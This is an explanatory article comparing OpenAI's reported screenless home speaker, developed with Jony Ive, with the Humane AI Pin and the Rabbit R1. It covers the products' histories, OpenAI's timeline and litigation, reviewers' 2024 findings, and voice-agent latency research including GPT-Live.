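# OpenAI's planned screenless device compared with the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

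## The Humane AI Pin, the Rabbit R1 and the terms of the comparison

The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1 are small devices that let their owners speak requests to an AI system without opening a phone app. Both reached their first buyers in the United States in April 2024. Each was a young company's first product, and reviewers panned both. Humane switched off the Pin in February 2025, but Rabbit still supports the R1. Interest in the two devices has revived because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is developing a screenless device with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and commentators keep comparing that plan with what happened to them in 2024.

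Whether it is fair to judge OpenAI's planned device against the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1 depends on what those two devices were, and they differed more than their frequent pairing suggests. Humane made a badge with a projector and hoped that people would eventually give up their phones. Rabbit made a pocket device with a touchscreen and a button, to be carried alongside a phone.

### The AI Pin

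Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, who had both worked at Apple, founded Humane in 2018. By the time they announced a product, they had raised about $230 million and hired about 200 people, around 40 per cent of whom had also worked at Apple. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the investors. OpenAI also gave the Pin access to its models, and Altman provided a warm endorsement for the launch announcement.

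Humane (2023) presented the Pin on 9 November 2023 as a "conversational and screenless" way to take AI everywhere. Wearers would not need to download or manage apps. Instead, an operating system called Cosmos would determine what a request needed and send it to the right service. The uses Humane listed included drafting messages in the wearer's tone, sorting through an inbox, streaming music from Tidal, interpreting between languages, and identifying food through the camera for people watching their diet.

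The Humane AI Pin consisted of a small computer worn on the outside of the clothes and a battery worn on the inside. Magnets held the two together through the cloth, and the battery powered the computer wirelessly. The computer had a camera, a depth sensor, motion sensors, a speaker, a touchpad across most of its face, and a light that came on whenever a sensor was active. Instead of a display panel, it had a laser projector that drew green text on the wearer's palm.

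According to Matuschak's *Humane*, the wearer pressed and held the face of the Pin and asked a question aloud. Humane had decided against a wake word, the phrase that activates assistants such as Alexa, so by its account the Pin did not listen until the wearer touched it. The answer came through the speaker or Bluetooth headphones. The wearer could also hold out a hand, read text projected onto it and control the projection with gestures. Photos, videos and notes went to a website, Humane.center.

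Humane began taking orders for the AI Pin on 16 November 2023, at $699 plus $24 a month, and shipped the first units the following April. Expectations were high by then. *Time* had named the Pin one of the best inventions of 2023 without a unit to test. The magazine's co-chairs, Marc and Lynne Benioff, were investors in Humane. Reviewers liked how the Pin looked but little else about it. Marques Brownlee, whose gadget reviews on YouTube draw millions of viewers, titled his video "The Worst Product I've Ever Reviewed... For Now".

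Within weeks Humane was reportedly looking for a buyer, at a price of between $750 million and $1 billion. On 18 February 2025 HP (2025) announced that it would pay $116 million, about half of what investors had put in by the time of the launch. HP acquired the Cosmos software, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and a group of Humane's engineers and designers, who became an internal laboratory called HP IQ. HP's plans for them involved PCs, printers and conference rooms, and it did not mention the Pin in its announcement.

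HP had bought Humane's software and taken on its staff, but no one had bought the Pin itself. Humane explained the shutdown to owners in a list of questions and answers on its support site, and the technology writer Gruber (2025) copied out the key dates. Sales stopped at once. Owners had ten days' notice that, at noon Pacific time on 28 February 2025, their Pins would lose their connection to Humane's servers and the company would permanently delete all customer data. Humane said that owners could still use "offline features like battery level", a line quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), but voice interaction and AI answers needed the servers and ended with them. Refunds went only to people whose Pins had shipped on or after 15 November 2024.

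### The Rabbit R1

Rabbit is a start-up in Santa Monica, California. Its founder, Jesse Lyu, had earlier sold Raven Tech, which made voice-operated software, to the Chinese search firm Baidu. When it launched the R1, Rabbit had raised $30 million, roughly an eighth of Humane's total.

Lyu complained that phones hold hundreds of apps that do not work together, and that people get lost among them. His remedy was software meant to operate apps and websites for the user, which Rabbit called a large action model, or LAM. According to Rabbit's launch statement of 9 January 2024, *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action*, the model would observe a person using an interface, learn the steps, and repeat them on Rabbit's computers in the cloud, even if the interface had since changed. Rabbit expected the LAM to handle "most of one's digital errands", from looking something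 up to researching and booking a trip or filling a grocery cart and paying for it.

By the time the first units were leaving the factory, Rabbit had shortened its January list. In *your questions about r1 and LAM*, the company promised conversation, web search, image recognition, translation and note-taking on the first day, plus music, generative AI, ride-hailing and food, which would run on the LAM. Travel booking would come later, once Rabbit had settled "some final regulatory details".

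The R1 is a bright orange square, 78 millimetres on a side and 13 thick, which Rabbit designed with the Swedish electronics firm Teenage Engineering. It weighs 115 grams and has a 2.88-inch touchscreen, a scroll wheel, a push-to-talk button and a camera that swivels to face forwards or back. The user presses the button and speaks, and the request goes to a data centre, where language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic) interpret it. The R1 then delivers any information the user asked for. If the request calls for an action, Rabbit's software opens the relevant service in the cloud and tries to carry out the action, using accounts that the owner has linked through a website called the rabbithole. The user scrolls through "cards" on the screen, one for each kind of activity.

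The R1 always had a touchscreen, though comparisons often blur this. Android Authority, for instance, described both gadgets as ways to reach AI services "without graphical user interfaces getting in the way", which fits the marketing of 2024 better than it fits the R1 itself. The mistake is understandable, because at launch the R1's screen did not respond like a phone's. Even opening the settings menu was a chore, according to Engadget's *Rabbit plots its redemption arc* (October 2025). Owners navigated with a complicated series of presses on the side button until a software update in September 2025, rabbitOS 2, made ordinary taps and swipes work throughout. An owner in 2024 could fairly have thought of the R1 as a push-to-talk device that also showed a picture. Still, it had a display, so its troubles can't be blamed on the lack of one, and this matters to the argument about OpenAI's device.

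Rabbit priced the R1 at $199 with no subscription, and expected the first American orders to arrive from 24 April 2024. The reception was as bad as the Pin's. Devindra Hardawar of Engadget called it "a $199 AI toy that fails at almost everything", and Brownlee found it barely reviewable. Many people asked, and still ask, why it could not be an app. When Rabbit announced the new software in 2025, Lyu conceded that there had been a "big gap" between what people expected and what the original version did.

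The R1's fate is unclear. Auton AI News, in *Why AI Hardware Startups Are Finally Retiring After a $1.2B*, reported that Rabbit had just announced it was retiring the device and moving to a phone app at $20 a month. The article is undated and quotes no announcement. It also says the 2024 devices had an "always listening" feature, although both makers had advertised the opposite.

Rabbit's own pages show that it was still selling the R1 in 2026, contrary to the claim that the device had been retired. Rabbit's *first major update of 2026* (2026) reported new funding and a two-week discount of 15 per cent on a new R1. In April 2026 Rabbit's support site described the device as "currently available to purchase", named 35 countries, and listed Amazon and Best Buy among the official retailers. Best Buy offered it at the original price of $199 in June. As of July, the press releases in Rabbit's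 *newsroom* included no discontinuation notice, and on 1 December 2026 Rabbit's product page still listed the R1 as a current product, "powered by rabbit OS3".

That last phrase may explain how the story started. Rabbit's timeline, *building in public*, says OS3 became generally available in 2026. OS3 is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks of several steps, and it does some of this work on the customer's own computers. Rabbit sells plans for it from $20 a month, the same figure as in the report of the supposed phone app. Customers can use OS3 in a web browser, through the messaging service Telegram, or by speaking to an R1. The R1 was once the only way to use Rabbit's software and is now one of three, a change that a careless reader could mistake for the end of the device. Rabbit is also planning a second device, a portable machine for programmers with a mechanical keyboard and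 what the company calls "a really good screen".

The R1 has outlived the Pin, but it could end the same way. Rabbit designed it to leave most of the computing to data centres, and its specifications require an internet connection. If Rabbit turned off its servers, the R1 would lose most of its functions.

### Screenless, voice-first, companion

Much of the argument over OpenAI's plan conflates three questions: whether a device has a display, how much it depends on speech, and whether its maker intends it to replace a phone. The terms below distinguish them.

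| Term | Meaning | AI Pin | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenless device | It has no display panel, though it may use lights, movement, sound or a projector | Yes | No |
| Voice-first | Its makers designed it mainly for speech, but other ways to give input or get output remain | Yes | Yes |
| Voice-only | Speech is the only practical way to give input and get output | No | No |
| Companion device | People use it alongside a phone | No | Yes |
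| Replacement device | Its maker sells it as a substitute for a phone | Yes, in the long run | Not at first |

The Pin counts as screenless because it had no panel, but its wearers could still read text projected onto their palms. Some descriptions from the time were more careful than Humane's own. Matuschak wrote of a "mostly screen-free" experience, and the South China Morning Post's *Humane, start-up founded by ex-Apple veterans, launches Microsoft-backed wearable Ai Pin* said it had "no traditional screen". A device with no projector would be more strictly screenless than the Pin, and its designers would have to use sound or a phone to do whatever the Pin did on the palm.

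The Pin had a touchpad, gestures and a projection, and the R1 had a wheel and a touchscreen, so neither product was voice-only. They therefore can't prove that voice-only gadgets fail, though people sometimes cite them as proof. They can show how well speech worked as the main input when users had a fallback, and how good the fallbacks were.

It is harder to say whether the two devices were meant to replace the phone, because both companies sent mixed signals. Both were standalone, meaning that they worked without a phone nearby, but a standalone device isn't necessarily a replacement. The Pin came with its own phone number and mobile service on T-Mobile's network, and needed no pairing. The R1 has a slot for a SIM card, and Rabbit called it both a "companion device" and "fully standalone" in the same announcement. Those descriptions are compatible, because a person can carry a standalone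 device as well as a phone.

The two makers had different hopes for their devices. The *South China Morning Post* reported at the launch that the Pin was "meant to eventually be a smartphone replacement", and the *Fortune* headline on its demise described it as "once hyped as a smartphone alternative" (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). Lyu was more guarded about the R1. Asked early in 2024 whether he wanted to replace the smartphone, he said no, or "At least not right away" (Fanatical Futurist, 2024). The R1 is therefore closer to a smartphone companion, though with ambitions to replace the phone.

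Lyu has described the difficulties of both accompanying the phone and replacing it. He told Engadget in 2025 that the biggest barrier to the R1, a companion device, is that "no one wants to carry around two devices". He added that phones hold things users will not trust an AI to handle, mainly banking apps. Any company that hopes to replace the phone has to solve that problem.

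## What OpenAI is building and how the comparison changed in 2026

If press reports are right, the first device OpenAI sells to the public will avoid the problem Lyu described, because its owners will leave it at home. The technology news site The Information, and later Bloomberg, described a home speaker with a camera, and Bloomberg added that it has no screen. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this, and its executives and lawyers have said very little about what the device is, though they have said a fair amount about when it will arrive.

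### From io to a home speaker

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would pay about $6.5 billion in stock for io, a year-old start-up that Ive had created to make AI devices. It was the largest purchase in OpenAI's history. About 55 engineers, designers and researchers joined OpenAI through the deal, according to The Star's *OpenAI unites with Jony Ive in US$6.5bil deal to create AI devices* (2025). The io staff have become OpenAI's hardware group, while Ive leads the project from his own design firm, LoveFrom, and is not an OpenAI employee. Forlini and Herrera (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, put the hardware group at more than 400 people, about twice Humane's staff when it announced the Pin.

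Altman and Ive promised "a new family of products", and Altman told Bloomberg they were making "a totally new kind of thing" (quoted in Quartz). In November 2025, the two said on stage that the first prototypes were ready. Altman complained that using current devices felt like "walking through Times Square", as Fortune (2025) reported, and said that people who had seen the new one were surprised by how simple it was. He also said it would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". These descriptions would fit either a pendant or a speaker.

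Outside predictions about the device conflicted. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that it would not be a wearable, according to Mezha's *Jony Ive called Rabbit and Humane bad products*. But Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, expected a device slightly larger than Humane's AI Pin that people might wear around their necks, according to Roth's *Jony Ive's AI gadget rumored to be 'slightly larger'*.

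The idea of a wearable lasted longer than the other idea. In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave an interview at Davos for Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*, but would not say whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else. India TV (2026), covering the interview, wrote that early reports pointed to an "audio-focused wearable device".

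In February, however, The Information reported that OpenAI's first product could be a speaker with a built-in camera, designed to learn about its users and their surroundings. The speaker would come out in early 2027, and OpenAI was also working on a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

On 14 July Bloomberg gave a much fuller description, citing people familiar with the project. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it. The speaker would have a rechargeable battery, so its owner could carry it from room to room. It would play music, control household appliances, answer questions and respond to messages, and it would use the owner's emails to learn about that person. Some of its mechanical parts would move on their own to make it seem alive. People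 inside OpenAI call it a computer built for AI and avoid the word "speaker".

OpenAI has already put its name on a small keypad for programmers, the Codex Micro, which it developed with the keyboard maker Work Louder. Customers began receiving it a day after Bloomberg's report. The keypad is a specialist desk accessory, so it offers little guide to how OpenAI will fare with a household product.

In August, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the device would be shaped like a doughnut, be about the size of a hockey puck and cost more than $300. Stuff (2026) gave the size as 7.6 centimetres. Two accounts of Gurman's report differ on moving parts. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) mentions them in its headline, whereas Stuff called earlier "movable" rumours "entirely overblown". Both could be right if parts of the speaker move but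 it cannot travel around a room by itself.

The basic idea of a home speaker with a camera is fairly well supported, because two news organisations reported it five months apart. The doughnut shape, the moving parts and the price all come from Bloomberg, and the many articles repeating them add no independent confirmation. A separate source told Forlini and Herrera that the design of the first device was final, which makes a late change of form less likely, but they also relied on Bloomberg for the form itself.

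### Unveiling and sale

OpenAI's firmest statement about timing comes from a trademark lawsuit. An audio start-up called iyO sued OpenAI in 2025, after OpenAI bought the similarly named io. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI told the court that it would not use the name "io" for its devices and that the first one "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027", as quoted by Complex. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, told the court that the company had not yet created any packaging or marketing materials.

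OpenAI had a reason to stress that sales were far off. In the same motion, it asked to postpone a hearing on the name from April 2026 to January 2027, about a month before the earliest possible launch, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026) reported. Judge Trina Thompson refused to take the promise about the name at face value and called the request "a red flag", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's 'io' Move Is 'Red Flag' in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026). The shipping date is still stronger evidence than an anonymous tip, because a company takes a risk if it misleads a court. However, OpenAI gave March 2027 only as the earliest possible date and did not commit to shipping then.

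The main statements on timing, in order, were these:

| Date | Who | Kind of evidence | Unveiling | First sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI and io, in a promotional video | Company statement | "Next year" | Not mentioned |
| November 2025 | Altman and Ive, on stage | Company statement | Not mentioned | Within two years |
| January 2026 | Lehane, to Axios | Company statement | Second half of 2026 | No commitment |
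| February 2026 | OpenAI, in the iyO case | Court filing | Not mentioned | After February 2027 |
| February 2026 | The Information | Press report | Not mentioned | Early 2027 |
| July 2026 | Bloomberg | Press report | 2026 | 2027 |

Much of the coverage conflated revealing the device with selling it. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) treated the court filing as a retreat from a goal of shipping by the end of 2026. But in the video, the two companies had said only that they looked forward to "sharing our work", and Lehane had declined to promise a 2026 sale weeks before the filing. Android Central's *OpenAI's audio-first hardware product could launch this year, and I'm excited* interpreted Lehane correctly at the time and raised the possibility of a reveal in 2026 and general sale in 2027. The filing disappointed people who had expected to buy the device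 in 2026, but it did not contradict what Lehane had said.

OpenAI now looks likely to miss its expected date for unveiling the device. It does not appear to have shown the device by early December 2026, and less than four weeks remain in the period Lehane named. Lehane had only called that timing "most likely", adding that "we will see how things advance".

Apple's lawsuit could delay the launch further. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware chief Tang Tan and the former iPhone engineer Chang Liu, alleging that they had taken trade secrets to help OpenAI build devices. OpenAI denies this. Three days after the suit, Bloomberg reported that the schedule had not changed (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*). At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's proprietary information (Claims Journal,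 2026, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*). OpenAI also agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continues, and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). None of this stops OpenAI from selling a speaker. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told Forlini and Herrera that the suit was more likely to slow and reshape the project than to end it, for instance if OpenAI had to redo engineering work or replace a supplier. In late October the court was still ordering OpenAI to give Apple more information (AppleInsider, 2026, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*), and it seems not to have ruled on the injunction by early December.

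### Ive and Altman on the 2024 devices

In the joint interview that he and Altman gave Bloomberg when they announced the io deal, Ive said of the AI Pin and the R1, "Those were very poor products." He added, "There has been an absence of new ways of thinking expressed in products." Lawler reported both remarks for The Verge. Ive was announcing a competing project, so he was not a neutral judge. In those remarks he criticized a general lack of new thinking, but he did not fault either company for relying on speech or for trying to move people away from phones, both of which his own project reportedly does.

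Altman's position is more awkward because he owned a large part of Humane. Roettgers, in *Sam Altman is the largest investor in Humane*, found from a filing in 2023 that Altman held 14.93 per cent, while the two founders held 13 per cent each. That autumn, shortly before the Pin's launch, news broke that Altman was discussing an AI device with Ive. Humane had to tell its stakeholders that it was not involved, according to The Information, which saw the message. Altman said the plans were at a "very nascent stage".

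Altman's public comments on the Pin were lukewarm, apart from the endorsement he gave Humane for its announcement. In October 2023, weeks before Humane presented the Pin, he told Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* that there was "something great to do" in AI hardware, "but I don't know what it is yet". He was then Humane's largest shareholder. On the day of the presentation, *The New York Times* published an interview in which he said that the Pin's success "will be up to customers to decide" and allowed that it might be "a bridge too far". The Verge covered both interviews in an article headlined *It sure seems like Humane investor Sam Altman doesn't care much* (2023).

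These remarks show that Altman had doubts about the Pin before anyone had reviewed it, but not what he learned from its failure. In their 2025 remarks, he and Ive didn't explain how their device would avoid the same faults.

### From Humane to the Echo

While people expected a wearable, the AI Pin was the natural comparison. In January, Axios cited it as an example of early AI gadgets that were "largely flops". The comparisons changed after Bloomberg reported in July that the device was a speaker. Within hours, *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater* (Wallace, 2026) compared it with Amazon's voice assistant instead of the iPhone. Two weeks later, *Jony Ive's first OpenAI hardware device sounds rather like ... a HomePad* (Lovejoy, 2026) likened it to the home hub that Apple was expected to release. Stuff said the August description resembled Amazon's early Echo speakers, except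 for the hole in the middle.

*OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) makes a less obvious comparison, to ElliQ, a device for older people that Intuition Robotics released in 2022. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp and has moving parts. It starts conversations several times a day with a joke or a question, and it adapts to its user over time. None of the other products resembles the reported speaker in all these ways. The comparison is imperfect because ElliQ also tracks its users' health and was designed for one age group, but it is a better guide than the Pin or the Echo to how people might react to a machine that moves and speaks to them unprompted.

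Writers continued to discuss the 2024 devices. Quiroz-Gutierrez also mentioned the Pin, and a week later Forlini and Herrera cited both the Pin and the R1 as warnings. Writers had earlier used the Pin to picture what OpenAI might make, but they now treated both products as evidence that buyers may reject an unfamiliar AI gadget from a company new to hardware.

How far that argument holds depends on whether OpenAI's speaker is an unfamiliar gadget. OpenAI's staff see it as the first of its kind, much as Humane and Rabbit saw theirs. If they are right, the company will have to teach people what the device is for, which neither start-up managed in 2024. But shoppers may see it as a smart speaker, a product that Amazon and Google have sold for years and have since equipped with generative AI. OpenAI would then need to show that its speaker is better than the one they already own, rather than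 explain the basic idea. Humane and Rabbit never had to do this because few of their buyers owned anything similar.

Like the Pin and unlike the R1, OpenAI's planned speaker has no screen. It may also have no visual display of any kind. The Pin could project answers onto the user's palm, but none of the reports describes a projector on the speaker. Unless OpenAI provides a phone app or some other fallback, its customers will depend on speech more than owners of either 2024 device did, and the speaker will depend heavily on the quality of OpenAI's voice technology, including its new GPT-Live system.

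The devices differ most in where people would use them. Humane's customers wore a camera on their chests in front of strangers, and the Pin had to work wherever they went, using a mobile network and a battery small enough to hang from a shirt. A speaker that moves between the laundry room and the bedroom avoids most of those demands. People at home can talk aloud without strangers hearing, though others in the household may still overhear. A camera in the home raises its own privacy problem, and Forlini and Herrera counted devices that record people there among the riskiest.

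A home speaker could not replace a phone either. Altman has talked of eventually replacing phones and computers with a family of products, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but a speaker that stays at home is no use to someone on a train. People would use it alongside a phone. Lyu's complaint that no one wants to carry two devices hardly applies here, and OpenAI can leave banking and other sensitive tasks to the phone. The harder question for buyers will be why they need the speaker when their phone already runs ChatGPT.

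Humane let expectations grow too high before the Pin's release, a mistake unrelated to the product's form. Platformer's *Is OpenAI making the same mistake Humane did?* discussed this problem in 2025, when expectations for the OpenAI device were already "sky-high" and Ive kept adding to them. Humane had five years of secrecy and a *Time* award behind it when reviewers got the Pin. OpenAI has spent $6.5 billion and promised a totally new kind of product, so people might see a decent smart speaker as a failure.

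The older comparison may suit some of OpenAI's later products better. Forlini and Herrera listed glasses and an AI pin among the devices rumoured to follow the speaker, and Stuff mentioned a pen. A pin, or a pendant of the kind Kuo described in 2025, would share nearly all the features that made the Humane comparison relevant: a small battery, use in public, and a camera pointed at other people. Kuo has also reported that OpenAI may be working on a smartphone in which AI agents replace apps. The R1 is the closer precedent for that phone, because Rabbit also pitched it as an alternative to apps. The evidence for all these products is weaker than for the speaker, consisting of rumours and an analyst's reports. OpenAI has confirmed only that it is developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era", as it told the court in the Apple case in October.

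## Speaking to the device: speed, errors and other people

The owner of a home speaker with no screen or projector has to rely mostly on speech, which both 2024 devices handled badly. Reviewers waited several seconds for simple answers, and many of the answers were wrong. Voice software has improved a great deal since then, but in an outside test, the waits with OpenAI's latest system were much longer than one would expect from the company's published figure. Talking to a machine also has drawbacks unrelated to speed.

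### One request, step by step

When someone asks an AI device whether it will rain, the device first needs a sign that the person is addressing it. Owners of the AI Pin pressed a touchpad and owners of the R1 pressed a button, while most home speakers listen for a wake word. The device records the question and sends the audio to a server, where one program turns the speech into text and another, the turn detector, detects when the person has finished speaking. A language model then writes an answer, perhaps after looking up the forecast. Another program turns the answer into speech, and the server sends the audio back to the device.

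Every step takes time, and if the first program drops a word, the language model works from the wrong sentence. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, argue that many apparent reasoning errors start this way, for instance when the software mishears the name of a medicine or mistakes a voice in the background for the patient's. They work for Hippocratic AI, which sells voice agents for health care.

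Two teams have timed the separate stages. Qiu, Chen and colleagues at Salesforce built a voice system mostly from commercial parts (*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, 2026). Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested three systems for a freight company by playing the same recorded lines to each and timing the replies as a listener would hear them (*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, 2026). The table combines both sets of measurements.

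| Stage | Time it adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the user has finished | 0.6 to 0.7 seconds | The system interrupts the user or waits too long |
| Turning speech into text | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, mostly during the wait above | It mishears a name or a number |
| Starting to write an answer | 0.3 to 0.7 seconds | The answer is wrong |
| Looking something up or using another service | 0.9 to 1.1 seconds | The service fails or returns the wrong thing |
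| Starting to speak | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds | The voice starts late |
| Carrying the sound to and from the servers | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds | Sound arrives late or with gaps |

These figures add up to between 1.3 and 2.3 seconds for a question the model can answer by itself, and between 2.2 and 3.4 seconds if it has to look something up. The turn detector can make the wait much longer. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that in 31 per cent of one system's replies, the detector wrongly classified the speaker's turn as unfinished, which delayed the reply by 2.5 seconds.

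Developers often report shorter waits because they start timing later. Qiu and colleagues report a wait of 0.755 seconds, the sum of three stages: the model's first word, the end of its first sentence and the start of the voice. The figure leaves out speech recognition and the 0.7 seconds of silence their system requires before it does anything.

A system can respond faster by preparing its reply before detecting that the user has finished speaking. *Voice-Light* (2026) describes a system that does this with a median latency of 0.76 seconds. The evidence is thin, since only one person tested it, over 36 turns, and the latency figure excludes any delay after the audio left the server.

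People also prepare their replies early, and they are much better at it. The usual gap between speakers is about a fifth of a second, even though planning an utterance takes more than 0.6 seconds (Levinson and Torreira, 2015, *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*). Listeners must therefore predict the end of a sentence and start composing a response while the other person is still talking. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* cites a comparison of ten languages in which the average gap ranged from 0.007 seconds in Japanese to 0.47 seconds in Danish. Even the Danish gap is shorter than the silence a typical turn detector waits for before the rest of the processing begins.

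A voice assistant probably doesn't need to reply as quickly as a person does in conversation. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's experience of AI characters got worse once delays passed four seconds. Four seconds is a more realistic standard for a gadget, and the 2024 devices often failed to meet it.

### What reviewers found in 2024

The AI Pin could take six seconds to answer a question about the weather, Wong wrote in the Inverse review *Humane’s Ai Pin Isn't Ready to Replace Your Phone*. Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant answered almost at once. David Pierce of The Verge, quoted by Boing Boing (2024), asked the Pin to make a note of a library book sale and waited ten seconds for an error message. In Tom's Guide's *Rabbit R1 review*, Mark Spoonauer asked the R1 how the stock market was doing and waited 11 seconds over Wi-Fi. These are individual timings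 of different requests, so they can't show which device was slower, but all were well over four seconds.

Reviewers complained less about mishearing. Wong found the Pin's transcriptions of dictated messages mostly accurate, and Spoonauer thought voice input on the R1 worked fairly well. But Dua Rashid wrote in Gizmodo that the R1 often misunderstood or ignored requests. In a companion piece on Gizmodo Australia, Rashid described asking for Avril Lavigne and getting Josh Levine. Names are a common weakness of speech recognition, and voice requests for music depend on them.

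Both devices also stated wrong answers as fact. Joe Maring, who lives in Michigan, reports in Digital Trends' *The Rabbit R1 is one of the worst gadgets I’ve ever reviewed* that the R1 gave him forecasts for Washington State, Houston and Minnesota. When he asked for the date of the 2024 NFL Draft on the day it began, the R1 gave the dates for 2022 and, a second later, those for 2023. When he asked what to see and eat in Paris, it opened the food delivery service DoorDash.

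Both devices also misidentified what was in front of their cameras. At 1:29 a.m., Wong asked the Pin to describe a living room with the blinds down. It described trees outside the window and, when Wong questioned this, added a white house and a blue sky. Pierce's R1 identified a red dog toy as a pepper and told him it was safe to eat, according to the review Siegler quotes in *No Rabbit Out of the Hat*. Sometimes the Pin had no answer. Gizmodo reported that it found nothing when Marques Brownlee asked about the Brooklyn Nets' next game, while a Google search on a phone quickly produced the answer.

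Most of these mistakes seem to have happened after the device had heard the question correctly. Neither better speech recognition nor a faster reply would have given Maring the right forecast. He concluded that if he had to check every answer on his phone, he might as well have used the phone in the first place. OpenAI's speaker will face the same objection if its answers are unreliable, however natural its voice sounds.

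### From a chain of programs to full-duplex voice

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of voice software. The original ChatGPT Voice was a chain of separate programs like the one above. It was slow and could lose information between stages, such as the speaker's tone, which disappears when speech becomes text. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that took in and produced sound. It was faster but still waited for silence before replying, so it could mistake a pause for the end of a request and interrupt. The third generation, GPT-Live, appeared on 8 July 2026 and is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and talk at the same time.

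Processing speech directly, without first converting it to text, can save a lot of time. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a model that did this began producing output within about 0.04 seconds in nine cases out of ten, compared with 0.8 seconds for a speech recogniser followed by a text model. These times are for the first fragment of output, not the first sound a user would hear.

Working directly on speech saves proportionally less time when the system also has to use other software. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 people making 100 requests that required other software, with hesitations and changes of mind. A chain built on OpenAI's Whisper and GPT-4o took 10.1 seconds to deliver its answers, while five models that worked directly on speech took between 4.3 and 8.4 seconds. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the chain gives some idea of why the waits on the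 Pin and the R1 were so long, although neither company's system was identical to it.

GPT-Live takes in sound continuously and, without a separate turn detector, decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use other software. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, or stay quiet if asked. When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, it passes the work to a larger model, initially GPT-5.5, and continues the conversation while it waits for the result.

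This division of labour gets around the trade-off between capability and speed, because the most capable models tend to be slow. Mukherjee and colleagues put the time to a first word at between 2 and 22 seconds for several leading models, far too long for a spoken reply. A quick model can fill the gap with talk, but the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) concede in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". They therefore load the conversation into the larger model at the start, before the user has asked anything hard. They also cut the number of round trips needed to open a connection from six to one. That would particularly help a household speaker, since people tend to use speakers in short bursts.

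OpenAI has not said which voice system its speaker will use. GPT-Live or a successor is the obvious candidate, because GPT-Live already runs ChatGPT Voice and the speaker is meant to be a physical version of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Uberti and Malkani also expect the technology to spread to more devices. At launch, GPT-Live could not combine voice with live video, which a speaker with a camera might need, but OpenAI said it was working on this.

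### How GPT-Live performs

OpenAI gives GPT-Live's latency as 0.8 seconds, while Popoca Moran and colleagues measured a median of 2.4 seconds from the listener's side. The figures are compatible because, by GPT-Live's own timestamps, the model started answering after about 0.8 seconds, but the sound then spent almost 1.4 seconds more in the network and OpenAI's servers. That extra delay hardly varied between replies. With very simple instructions and nothing to look up, the first sound came after about 1.2 or 1.3 seconds, still about six times the usual gap between speakers in human conversation.

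In the test, GPT-Live was not clearly faster than the better of the two chains, which had a median of 2.6 seconds. It did start speaking about half a second sooner, often with "mm" or "let me check". Replies that used other software took 3.1 seconds, so a weather forecast might arrive in about half the time Wong waited for the Pin. But Wong was comparing the Pin with assistants that answered almost immediately, and people who already own an Alexa speaker may judge OpenAI's device by the same standard.

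The improvement in accuracy was larger. GPT-Live got 1.5 per cent of words wrong, compared with 5 and 6 per cent for the chains. It got 3 per cent of sums of money wrong, compared with 13 per cent for both chains. In one recording the speaker says "eighteen thousand" and then corrects it to "eighteen thousand five hundred". GPT-Live had the right figure whenever its reply showed which one it had understood, while the chains nearly always had the wrong one. The chains also tended to treat a murmured "ok" as an answer, and in 5 of 30 calls they closed a deal because of one, which GPT-Live never did. These results all come from recordings of one man speaking Spanish at telephone quality, and a household would have a wider range of voices.

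Talking while other software works also introduces a new kind of error. GPT-Live started speaking before it had the result in about two-thirds of the replies that depended on checking a price or other terms. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, more than its limit, after the checking software had rejected the amounts it tried. A home speaker would make the same kind of error if it said "that's booked" before the booking had gone through.

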